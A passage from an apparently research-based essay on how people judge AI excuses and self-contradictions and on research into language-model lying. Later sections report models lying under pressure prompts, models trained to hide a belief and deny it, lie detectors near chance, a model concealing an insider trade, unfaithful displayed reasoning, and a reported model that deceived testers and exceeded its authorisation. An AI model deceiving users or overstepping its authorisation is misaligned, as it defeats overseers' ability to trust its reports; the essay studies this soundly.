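| Told Maria that her husband would be home soon | 55% | 22% | 62 | 23 |
| Secretly filmed a guest | 73% | 20% | 78 | −75 |
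| Claimed that it would be sore | 55% | 23% | 60 | −39 |

The groups in the published results add up to 496 people, not 498, but two missing participants would hardly change the averages.

Participants considered the false claim of soreness about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the claim. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the soreness claim, because philosophers disagree about whether a robot that imitates feelings is deceiving anyone, but the results did not support that prediction.

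Rosero and colleagues also asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour. For the lie to Maria, 58% gave one of the common justifications, usually that it prevented harm or spared her feelings. Only 27% gave one for the robot's claim that it was sore, and nearly all of them said the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. Another 28% mentioned its programming or said a robot cannot deceive, and 23% said its behaviour could not be justified.

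About three-quarters of those who read about the soreness thought that nobody except the robot had deceived anyone. Even among those who mentioned that someone had programmed it, 62% did not accuse anyone else. By contrast, most people who read about the secret filming also accused the owner or manager of the property. A company whose chatbot makes up feelings might therefore escape some of the blame, at least if users see no obvious benefit to the company.

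The experiment is an imperfect test of stress excuses. The robot was not explaining a fault, and its complaint shifted work to someone else, which may account for much of the disapproval. Each type of deception appeared in only one story, so sympathy for Maria could explain why people approved of the lie. Only 72% of participants in the soreness group identified the expressions of pain when asked which behaviour they had been judging. Participants also learned from the story whether the robot had feelings, which a real user would have to decide for herself.

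Still, the results show that many people consider a machine's false claim about its feelings deceptive, even when they could have dismissed it as small talk. If a user accuses an AI of making a false statement and it replies that it panicked, the user may consider that reply another false statement.

### Reasons from an AI and from a person

Replying to a customer complaint is closer to making an excuse, because the agent has to respond to a failure. In *Tackling tricky complaints*, Lan, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a company has to reply to a complaint about a problem it doesn't intend to fix soon. An evasive reply makes a vague promise, while a reasoned reply, which they call "rationalized hiding", gives a justification such as a technical constraint. Both conceal what the company intends.

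Their three experiments had 820 participants in total. In the first, 306 people imagined complaining that an app had no night mode. The evasive reply said that the company would "strive to improve it in future versions", while the reasoned one cited technical compatibility and limited development resources. In the second, 212 people imagined that some of their social media posts had disappeared. The evasive reply said that the technical team would investigate and aim to fix the problem. The reasoned reply blamed "recent uncontrollable network turbulence", which it said had also affected many other apps.

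Participants read the same reply, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. They then rated how willing they were to forgive.

| Complaint and reply | Willingness to forgive, AI agent | Willingness to forgive, human agent |
|---|---|---|
| No night mode, evasive reply | 5.32 | 4.88 |
| No night mode, reasoned reply | 4.08 | 4.76 |
| Lost posts, evasive reply | 5.54 | 4.80 |
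| Lost posts, reasoned reply | 3.77 | 4.58 |

All four differences between the AI and the human were statistically significant. Participants were more forgiving of the AI than of the human when the two were vague, but more forgiving of the human when they gave a reason.

Across both experiments, people were least willing to forgive when an AI blamed network turbulence. On Weiner's account, this excuse should have helped, since the cause is external and the reply calls it uncontrollable. Part of the reason may be that this reasoned reply said the data was lost, while the evasive reply offered some hope of a repair. But that cannot explain why the same reasoned reply worked better from a human.

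In the second experiment, Lan and colleagues also measured perceived negative motives and sincerity. Participants saw fewer negative motives behind an evasive reply from the AI (2.69) than from the human (3.32). When the reply gave a reason, they found the human more sincere (4.60) than the AI (3.93). A statistical analysis suggested that these perceptions account for part of the difference in forgiveness. But the researchers didn't manipulate the perceptions, and participants rated them after rating their willingness to forgive, so these ratings may partly reflect how forgiving people felt.

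Lan and colleagues suggest that a human agent who admits to being unable to help risks looking incompetent, which makes the admission seem candid. People take the same sentence from an AI as a programmed response that carries no such risk. Credibility ratings did not show the same pattern, so people may have thought the AI's reason insincere more than they disbelieved it.

This suggests that blaming panic would work poorly for an AI. Admitting to panic can make a person seem candid because it is embarrassing, but the admission doesn't embarrass a chatbot. However, the experiments did not ask whether the agent had lied. Network problems are also easier to believe than fear, because a computer system can have them.

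The third experiment suggests that excuses might work better for a more capable AI. Lan and colleagues told 302 people either that an AI could handle only basic dialogue or that it could understand context and respond much as a person would. Participants were more forgiving of the capable AI when it gave a reason (4.03, compared with 3.04 for the basic one) and of the basic AI when it was evasive (4.17, compared with 3.22 for the capable one). Neither perceived motives nor sincerity explained this pattern. The reasoned reply was also strange, because it told users who had complained about pop-up advertisements that the relevant teams had approved the function, and advised them to hold their phones steady.

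### Sympathy or suspicion

These findings lead to opposite predictions about an AI that says it panicked. People might see it as more human and sympathize with it, or they might not believe the claim and become more suspicious.

The best evidence for sympathy comes from *Believing in BERT* (2016), in which a robot dropped an egg. One version of the robot said "I'm sorry" with an exaggerated look of sadness, while another showed no regret. At least six participants reacted visibly to the sad robot, and three appeared to mirror its expression. One said that you "couldn't help feeling sympathy when it dropped the egg". Another thought it looked sad when it didn't get the job it had asked for, although nobody had programmed it to react. So people may respond to a machine's apparent feelings even if they would say on a questionnaire that it has none.

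A chatbot that claims panic in text has no facial expression to support the claim. The sad robot also had an obvious accident to apologise for, so its honesty was not in question. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, people preferred an empathic written apology after the chatbot used a gender stereotype, but the apology addressed the user's feelings, not the chatbot's distress.

Seeming human can also backfire. Research reviewed by Lan and colleagues suggests that a human-like AI may leave customers more dissatisfied after a serious failure, and losing a database is serious. In the driving simulation, the robot that apologised from the bottom of its heart lost more trust than the one that simply said it was sorry, though the first robot had also admitted deceiving the driver.

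Both predictions could be partly right, because a user can feel sorry for a chatbot and forgive it while still believing that it lied. Experiments that measure only forgiveness would miss that belief. If the suspicion prediction is right, "I panicked and gave you the wrong answer" should make a chatbot seem more deceptive than "I gave you the wrong answer by mistake", especially to people who doubt that it can feel.

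For a text-only system such as a coding agent, suspicion seems the more likely result. An AI that says it was overloaded may avoid suspicion, because users can take the word in a technical sense. Saying "I panicked and covered it up" is much worse. Users who believe it will conclude that the AI lied to them, and those who think an AI cannot panic may decide that it is now lying about its feelings too. Only people who treat it as a stock phrase will be mostly unaffected.

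## How well the experiments support these findings

No published experiment seems to have compared whether people think a self-contradicting AI lied when it gives no excuse, blames an error, or blames stress. The prediction that claiming panic would make a coding agent look more deceptive therefore rests on studies of other situations, such as a robot saying it will be sore. The closest experiment is an older one in which participants heard a robot blame an error and then judged whether it had lied.

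### The closest experiment

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) measured retaliation and trust in the game where a robot named Echo broke its promise not to use a power-up. They also asked the 82 players to rate their agreement with the statement "Echo lied to me" from 1 to 7.

When Echo froze the player's spaceship, it either claimed a mistake ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!") or suggested that it had acted on purpose ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). At the end of the round, it either apologised or denied pushing the button.

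| First reaction | At the end of the round | Players who retaliated at the first chance | Agreement that Echo lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | Apology | 14% | 5.05 |
| "I hit the wrong button!" | Denial | 29% | about 5.7 |
| "You're immobilized!" | Apology | 30% | 6.50 |
| "You're immobilized!" | Denial | 60% | 5.05 |

The figure of 5.7 follows from the average for all players, which was 5.56.

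Among players who received an apology, those who had heard the error excuse were less convinced that Echo had lied than those who had heard it gloat, by 1.45 points. With about 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4 points. This is the best evidence so far that an error excuse makes people less likely to think a machine lied. But no version of Echo broke its promise without comment, so the gloating may have raised the rating rather than the excuse lowering it. Even players who heard both the excuse and an apology leaned towards agreeing that Echo had lied. They may have disbelieved the excuse, or taken "lied" to mean only that Echo had broken its word.

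The last row describes the case in this literature closest to a self-contradicting AI. Echo announced that it had immobilised the player, then said about a minute later that it hadn't. Yet these players were less sure that it had lied than those whose robot gloated and then apologised. Sebo and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the idea that the denial looked like a second lie. Perhaps Echo's added remark, "I don't know how that happened", made some players suspect a malfunction, while the apology ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did") removed any doubt about the broken promise. If so, a machine can seem more dishonest when it confesses than when it contradicts itself, because the contradiction can look like a malfunction, but twenty people are too few to establish that.

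### What the main studies measured

The table lists this experiment with the others most relevant to the question. "Belief given" means participants learned what the speaker believed.

| Study | Self-contradiction shown? | Belief given? | Excuse varied? | Judgement measured | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer, 2021 | No | Yes | No | Lying, intent to deceive, blame | 333, United States |
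| Rao and colleagues, 2025 | No, the reply conflicted with the user's remark | No | No | Irony, misunderstanding or politeness | 59, Chinese-language dialogues |
| Jones and colleagues, 2026 | In 4% of conversations, not by design | No | No | Reliance, suspected error, suspected instruction to mislead | 123 students in the first of four experiments |
| Sebo and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, when the robot denied the act | Only through the robot's reaction | Error excuse or gloating | Lying, trust, retaliation | 82, United States |
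| Rogers and colleagues, 2023 | No, a false warning came to light | In three of five replies | Apologies, none blaming an error | Trust | 341 online, 20 in person |
| Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Apology with or without an explanation | Preference | 162 |
| Rosero and colleagues, 2024 | No | In part | No | Deceptiveness, approval | 498 |
| Lan and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Vague reply or stated reason | Forgiveness, motives, sincerity | 820 in three experiments |

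In these studies, no participant saw a contradiction and then chose whether it was a lie, an error or indifference to the truth.

Some researchers have shown users inconsistent answers from a chatbot, but they then asked about trust rather than lying. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) surveyed 31 graduate students after they completed tasks. Students who noticed more inconsistency tended to report more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.617). The students reported both measures themselves, so those who had already lost trust may have looked harder for inconsistencies.

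In the experiment behind *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), showing users several responses to one prompt had no significant effect on how they saw the system, and one user thought the variation made it more human-like. But an interface that displays several answers presents variation as normal, and a user who catches a chatbot reversing itself gets no such hint. A survey in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) asked users hypothetically whether they would still trust a model that answered the same question inconsistently. The effect on trust was moderate, and much smaller than when a model was confused about its own identity.

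### Trust scores as evidence about intent

A trust score is a poor guide to whether a particular person suspects a lie. In the game with Echo, players who were surer that the robot had lied trusted it less (r = −0.56), but the two ratings shared only about 31% of their variance. Behaviour can be even more misleading. Players whose robot gloated and then denied the act retaliated by far the most, though they were among the least convinced that it had lied.

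Asking separately about intent does not always solve the problem. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship and analysed 179 people's answers. In one video, a man or a robot cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling a hit a miss. Cheating lowered the player's score for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness by 3.5 points on a seven-point scale for the man and 3.3 for the robot. It raised the "intentionality" rating by only 0.8 points for the man and 0.4 for the robot, and the difference between those two increases could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

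Participants rated even honest players about 5 out of 7 for intentionality, presumably because people also play fairly on purpose. The item therefore measured whether the player acted deliberately, not whether he meant to deceive. Ullman and colleagues suspect that it confused participants.

Trust also depends on what is at stake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), many users adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. 49% said that experience with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. One user reported becoming "a bit suspicious" but not using the tool less, and another said that ChatGPT can make mistakes as a human can. A user who forgives an error and one who suspects a lie but doesn't much care could have the same trust score.

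### Questions that suggest the answer

Kneer asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether Ken had lied. The agreement item about Echo was also one-sided, since it offered an accusation and no alternative. People may agree that a speaker lied even if the idea would never have occurred to them without the researcher raising it.

People seem to accuse AI of lying less often when they answer in their own words. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 28 people responded to a scenario in which a chatbot helping to plan a holiday makes increasingly fantastical suggestions. Fifteen considered this bad behaviour, and only seven used language that implied deception, such as "lying" or "making up". A more common complaint was that the system predicts likely text without checking facts. These figures are not directly comparable with Kneer's, because he told participants what Ken thought.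 Some participants also found the holiday scenario harmless because the user seemed to know it was a joke. Still, most participants described a false output without attributing any intent.

People sometimes make the accusation of lying unprompted. When Sebo and colleagues asked players what had influenced their choice of power-up, one wrote that they wanted "to get Echo back for lying to me". Asking an open question before any mention of lying would show how common this is.

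A yes-or-no question also doesn't show who rejects its premise. When Rosero and colleagues asked people to justify the robot's behaviour, some mentioned programming or said a robot cannot deceive: 14 of about 170 who had read about the lie to Maria, 25 of about 160 who had read about the secret filming, and a larger share of those who had read about the soreness. People who think robots cannot deceive will answer "no" to "Did it lie?", as will people who think this robot made an honest mistake, but the first group would answer "no" whatever excuse the robot offered.

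### From stories and robots to chatbots

The narrator of a vignette makes clear to readers that a statement is false, but real listeners may not notice. In *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024), a robot head with an animated face taught ten short lessons to 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Eight of the lessons were misleading, including one that claimed penguins are common in Suriname. Most of the pupils were deceived, so they never considered whether the robot had lied.

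No study seems to have presented the same contradiction both in a written story and in a live exchange. In the driving simulation, a higher share of participants obeyed the robot in person than online, but only 20 people took part in person, and the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also a difference in obedience, not in whether people thought the robot was lying.

Researchers at Drexel University recorded the brain activity of people making decisions face to face with either an expressive or a motionless robot. Errors by the expressive robot produced more activity in prefrontal regions associated with social reasoning, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. On Robohub, the researchers suggest that expressive cues make people see a mistake as a social violation instead of a technical malfunction. If they are right, experiments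 with plain text may underestimate how readily people suspect a chatbot with an expressive voice or face. However, activity in these regions does not show that anyone thought the robot had lied.

Replications cover only part of the evidence. Two later experiments replicated Elaine Short's finding that people see intent in a robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors. In the more recent one, *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), 80 people played 30 rounds against a robot. Depending on the version, it cheated, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand. Coders who did not know which version a player had seen found more talk of beliefs, intentions or desires in players' written answers after cheating than after stretching. Cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults on this measure.

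The cheating robot in that experiment changed its hand gesture to win. According to Yasuda and colleagues' descriptions, neither of the later experiments repeated the version in which Short's robot only announced a false result. That version is more relevant to chatbots, which contradict themselves in words.

Findings about excuses are less consistent. In one experiment, people trusted an AI doctor more when it took responsibility than when it blamed something external. But in *When Robots Say No*, a robot departed from a person's instructions and then blamed its integrity, its ability or an external cause, or gave no explanation. Blaming an external cause repaired trust best, and blaming integrity worst. The two experiments differ in the machine, the task and the kind of failure, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a coding agent.

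The participants are also a narrow group. The people who played against Echo came from Yale and the surrounding town, and their average age was 21. Those in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were psychology students of about the same age. Kneer's participants were in the United States, while Rao and colleagues used Chinese dialogues. Language and culture might partly explain why their results differ, but nobody has run both tasks in both places.

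Finally, many of the experiments used old machines. Echo was a small humanoid robot playing a tablet game, and a hidden operator controlled the robot that played rock-paper-scissors. By 2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to figures that Jones and colleagues cite. These users have seen plenty of chatbot errors, which could make an error excuse more believable than it was in 2019. But they have also heard many chatbot apologies, which could make them less receptive to another. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger.

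### A direct test

A decisive experiment would need six groups, one for each combination of speaker (human or AI) and excuse (none, error or stress). Suppose every participant reads the same exchange with a software company's support agent. On Monday the agent says that deleted projects cannot be restored. Asked the same question on Tuesday, it says that they can, then admits that Monday's answer was wrong. In one version it stops there, in another it adds that it had misread the help pages, and in a third it adds that it had been under pressure and panicked.

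The agent has to admit the fault in all three versions. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the admission rather than the excuse. Participants should also have no opinion of their own on the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a model's wrong answers more often than with its right ones (78% versus 67%), because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

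Participants would first write down why they think Monday's answer was wrong, then choose between three descriptions, shown in random order: the agent knew the answer was false and wanted the customer to believe it (a lie), the agent believed the answer (an error), or the agent did not care whether it was true. Questions about trust, forgiveness and the company's responsibility would come last so they could not influence the choice. The researchers would also need to check that participants believed what they read about the speaker, since many people who talked to a human advisor in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues thought the advisor was an AI.

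The accounts in the earlier sections predict different results.

| Account | No excuse | Error excuse | Stress excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge humans and AIs alike | Equal shares of "lie" answers | Equal falls in "lie" answers | The same change for both |
| People assume that machines make errors | Fewer "lie" answers for the AI | Little change for the AI, a larger fall for the human | More "lie" answers for the AI if people take panic as a motive |
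| People discount excuses that cost the speaker nothing | No specific prediction | A fall for the human only | Little change for the AI |
| People distrust an AI that claims feelings | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | More "lie" answers for the AI than with no excuse |
| People sympathise with an AI that claims feelings | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | More forgiveness for the AI, perhaps with no fall in "lie" answers |
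| People think chatbots are indifferent to truth | More "did not care" answers for the AI | Little change for the AI | Little change for the AI |

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 50% of people call the AI's contradiction a lie when it gives no excuse, and 35% do so when it blames an error. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

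n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.425 × 0.575) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

Here 0.425 is the average of the two shares and 0.15 is the difference between them. Six groups of 170 make 1,020 people. If the researchers had to exclude about one in six participants, as Kneer did, they would need to recruit roughly 1,220. With only 20 people per group, as in the game with Echo, they would have about a 16% chance of detecting the fall.

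A sample of 1,020 would still be too small to test some of the predictions in the table. Showing that an error excuse lowers "lie" answers by 15 points for a human and not at all for an AI requires comparing two differences, which would need about 340 people per group, or just over 2,000 in all. If the excuse also worked for the AI but only half as well, the researchers would need about 1,360 per group. The sample size also depends on how many people call the contradiction a lie when no excuse is given. If only 20% do, because they assume a machine has made an error, an excuse can lower that share by at most 20 points, and detecting a drop to 10% requires about 200 people per group. A small pilot study could measure this starting level before the researchers choose a sample size.

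A second experiment could replace the written exchange with a live chatbot instructed to contradict itself. Jones and colleagues have shown that live models can argue for assigned answers, although some false positions were hard for the models to maintain coherently. The chatbot could wait before admitting its mistake, so that the researchers could count how many participants notice the contradiction and how many accuse it of lying before being asked.

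## What contradictions and excuses reveal about the model itself

Such experiments could show how often people call a self-contradicting AI a liar, but not how often they are right. That depends on why language models contradict themselves, and many of their contradictions serve no aim. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of a lie when a model answers a neutral question correctly, then gives the opposite answer once the prompt gives it a reason to. Even then, researchers disagree about whether the model believed its first answer.

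### Contradictions without an aim

Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, they can contradict themselves by chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p. The chance that two separate runs disagree is then:

probability of a contradiction = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability 0.99, two independent samples conflict about 2% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, they conflict 48% of the time. Random contradictions are therefore most common on questions where the model has no settled answer. A speaker with no settled answer is guessing, which is not lying, although stating a guess as fact may show indifference to truth.

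Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured how often ChatGPT changes its answer to an identical prompt. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each one was true. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and with GPT-5 mini in 2025.

| Answers to ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
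| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 86.8% of the hypotheses. SciTechDaily reported that it was consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that figure counts only the hypotheses it got right every time and omits those it got wrong every time. The hypotheses on which its answers varied include the ones Mesut Cicek mentions in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, where ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

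Most users ask a question at most twice, not ten times. The published figures imply that two randomly chosen answers from GPT-5 mini to the same hypothesis would conflict 3% to 7% of the time, far below the 27% assumed for the noisy speaker in the earlier calculation. The rate should be even lower for well-known facts, because predicting how a marketing study turned out is harder than recalling them. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, and more capable ones have appeared since.

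Consistency did not make the answers reliable. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research did not support, because it tended to label any hypothesis true. Such a model might label a claim true and later label its opposite true, though Cicek and colleagues did not test reversed versions of their hypotheses.

Real conversations add other causes of contradiction. Users reword their questions, and a small change in wording can shift the probabilities enough to reverse the answer. A chatbot may also lack the context it had before, because it can use only the text its software supplies. A new session may begin without the earlier conversation, and in a long session the software may have cut or summarised the beginning.

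Finally, a chatbot may give in when the user objects. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The AI advisor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues sometimes gave in, although it was told to defend its position.

### When a contradiction points to a lie

Showing that a contradiction is a lie requires establishing what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 test cases. It uses the usual definition of lying and treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to mislead.

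Ren and colleagues test models on facts they can check, such as whether the United States poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about each fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions whose answers depend on the same fact. Separately, they give the model a pressure prompt, a scenario in which telling the truth would conflict with some other goal. Another language model records what each reply asserts. The researchers count a lie if the tested model's statement under pressure contradicts the belief expressed in its neutral answers, but not if it evades the question or its neutral answers disagree with one another.

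*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. Some require the model to invent statistics or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In "doubling down" prompts, the model has already produced a falsehood and may repeat it or take it back. Another kind gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, so those cases need no neutral questions.

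Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list exact lying rates for ten. Of those ten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

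Chance cannot explain most of these lies. Suppose a model has only a leaning on a yes-or-no fact and answers each of the five neutral questions, and then the pressure prompt, independently with the same probability p of "yes". The probability that it gives five matching answers and then contradicts them is:

p × (1 − p) × [p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴]

This never exceeds about 7% for any value of p. The lie rates are several times higher, so the pressure prompts must have changed the answers.

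A user can apply the same reasoning to a suspicious answer by asking the question again in new conversations, with the same documents available but no hint of which answer they want.

| Answers to repeated neutral questions | Answer in the disputed conversation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| They vary | True or false | Chance, or indifference to truth |
| Consistently false | False | Honest error |
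| Consistently true | False, with no apparent reason | Chance, wording or missing context |
| Consistently true | False, when the prompt rewards a falsehood | Possible lie |

The last reading is no more than "possible" because the method does not test for intent. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, then assumed the intent from the scenario. Their automatic labels are also imperfect, matching their hand labels 86.4% of the time on 150 cases.

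### Models trained to hide what they believe

If a lie left a consistent trace inside a model, researchers could look for it directly, without relying on contradictions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well such lie detectors work. The tests first required models that were certainly lying. These are hard to produce, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just repeat it as a reflex.

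They therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One version believed that the user was a woman. When it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it chose feminine forms such as "allée". When the user asked directly, it wrote in its displayed reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then claimed in its answer to have no information about gender.

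Cooney and colleagues tested whether the belief went beyond the training examples by giving these models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly. The versions based on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks. Their denial is therefore much more like a human lie than a plain reversal in conversation is, because the belief also guides what the model does when no one is asking about it.

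Three of the detectors did not read the model's reasoning. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they correctly labeled honest. Guessing would score 0.50. "Instructed lies" are lies the researchers told the same base models to tell.

| Detector | What it examines | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
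| Apollo probe | The model's internal activity during its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Its internal activity as it answers a question about whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions test | How strongly it leans towards "yes" or "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the displayed reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This result is partly due to selection, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

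Tools with access to a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on these lies, so a user who reads only the answers should not expect to recognise a lie by its style. Displayed reasoning can help when it states the deception openly, but the absence of such a statement does not show that the model was honest.

### Whether models have beliefs to contradict

The MASK method assumes that a model keeps the same belief when researchers change the prompt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this is often doubtful. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, told the company's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The claim looks like a lie when compared with Gemini's usual answer, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed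 what Gemini believed about itself. They did not see the same effect when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen.

The model may also be playing a part. One MASK scenario casts it as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether security has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions, beginning with "I snap to attention". If it was writing a character, its false answer may not be a lie, just as an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. The Gemini models also judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less realistic than instructions taken from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about realism may have prompted the suspicion.

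Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence, which could genuinely change a model's belief, and avoided openly fictional or silly scenarios. These precautions make a changed belief less likely but do not rule out role-play.

Role-play is also a weaker defence outside the laboratory. If a company instructs its chatbot to play a sales agent and the chatbot tells a customer that a faulty product is safe, the customer has been deceived, whether or not the model meant to deceive him. He never agreed to role-play, and the company that wrote the part is an obvious candidate for blame.

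A model's actions can help establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that catching a chatbot in a contradiction is easy, but it is hard to tell which statement the chatbot believes when it only produces text. An agent also takes actions, which can provide further evidence. If it avoids a file because of its errors and then tells the user that the file is correct, its behaviour suggests that it believes the file contains errors. The French translations in the study by Cooney and colleagues serve the same purpose.

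*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on "scheming", a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed his recordings systematically, he found that trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs.

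Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research. In one well-known test, a model managing a share portfolio is told by email that the company is doing badly, and is also given an illegal insider tip. It sometimes trades on the tip, then conceals it when its manager asks about the trade. Summerfield and colleagues object that such scenarios may invite the behaviour they are meant to detect, and that some apparent deception may be simple factual error. They add that a model given two conflicting goals may waver between them, which would not seem sinister if the goals were about which dessert to recommend.

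The criticism applies most strongly to single transcripts. MASK compares neutral and pressured answers across many cases, and Cooney and colleagues included control questions about things their models had no reason to hide. Neither relies on anecdotes, though both use artificial situations. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question describing models in human terms, though they do not propose abandoning human comparisons altogether. One alternative they discuss is to treat what a model writes as a simulation of human behaviour rather than a sign of inner states, and to avoid assigning it intentions. Smith and colleagues use a definition of belief that fits this cautious approach, under which a system has a belief to the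 extent that assuming it does helps predict what the system will do. Calling a model a liar in that sense is a claim about how it will behave in other situations, not about what it is like to be the model, if it is like anything.

### A model held back partly over deception

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over safety concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Rai in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond what testers had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short both in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

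Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, with further training that rewards correct behaviour.

False claims about completed work are close to what Lemkin complained of, and testers can check them against the record. But neither news report gives a rate or explains how OpenAI distinguished deception from carelessness or confusion.

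The decision is still a good reason not to treat every false statement by an AI as an innocent error. A user should start with a probability above zero that a model is deceiving her, and probably a higher one for an agent reporting on its own work than for a chatbot answering a general question. Nobody can yet put a reliable number on that probability. The MASK percentages can't provide one, because Ren and colleagues chose situations that tempt models to lie, and most conversations don't.

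### Whether a model can explain its own answer

An excuse is informative only if the speaker has some access to the cause it names. People's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable, but a language model has the additional problem that it produces an explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on the process that produced the first answer.

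Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments that tested this. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an answer that a person had supposedly given. The hint often made the models switch to the answer it suggested. The researchers then checked whether the models' displayed reasoning mentioned the hint.

Summerfield and colleagues report the result in two incompatible ways. They write in one passage that the models mentioned the hint in 20–30% of cases, and in another that the models failed to mention it in 20–30%. The first version fits the conclusion they attribute to the original research, that displayed reasoning does not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. Either way, the reasoning left out a real influence at least a fifth of the time. These omissions are not necessarily concealment, because a model may have no usable record of what influenced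 it.

Models do better when asked whether an earlier statement was false. After GPT-4o answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. But this figure does not show how often GPT-4o said it had lied when its answer was honest.

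That result does not show that a model can report its motives. A model can answer "Was that true?" by rereading the conversation and comparing its earlier statement with what it would say now. But to answer "Why did you say it?", it would need information about how it produced the statement, which the conversation may not contain. An AI may therefore be quite reliable when it says "I gave you the wrong date" but may be inventing the reason when it adds "because I confused two orders."

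### Confession by accusation

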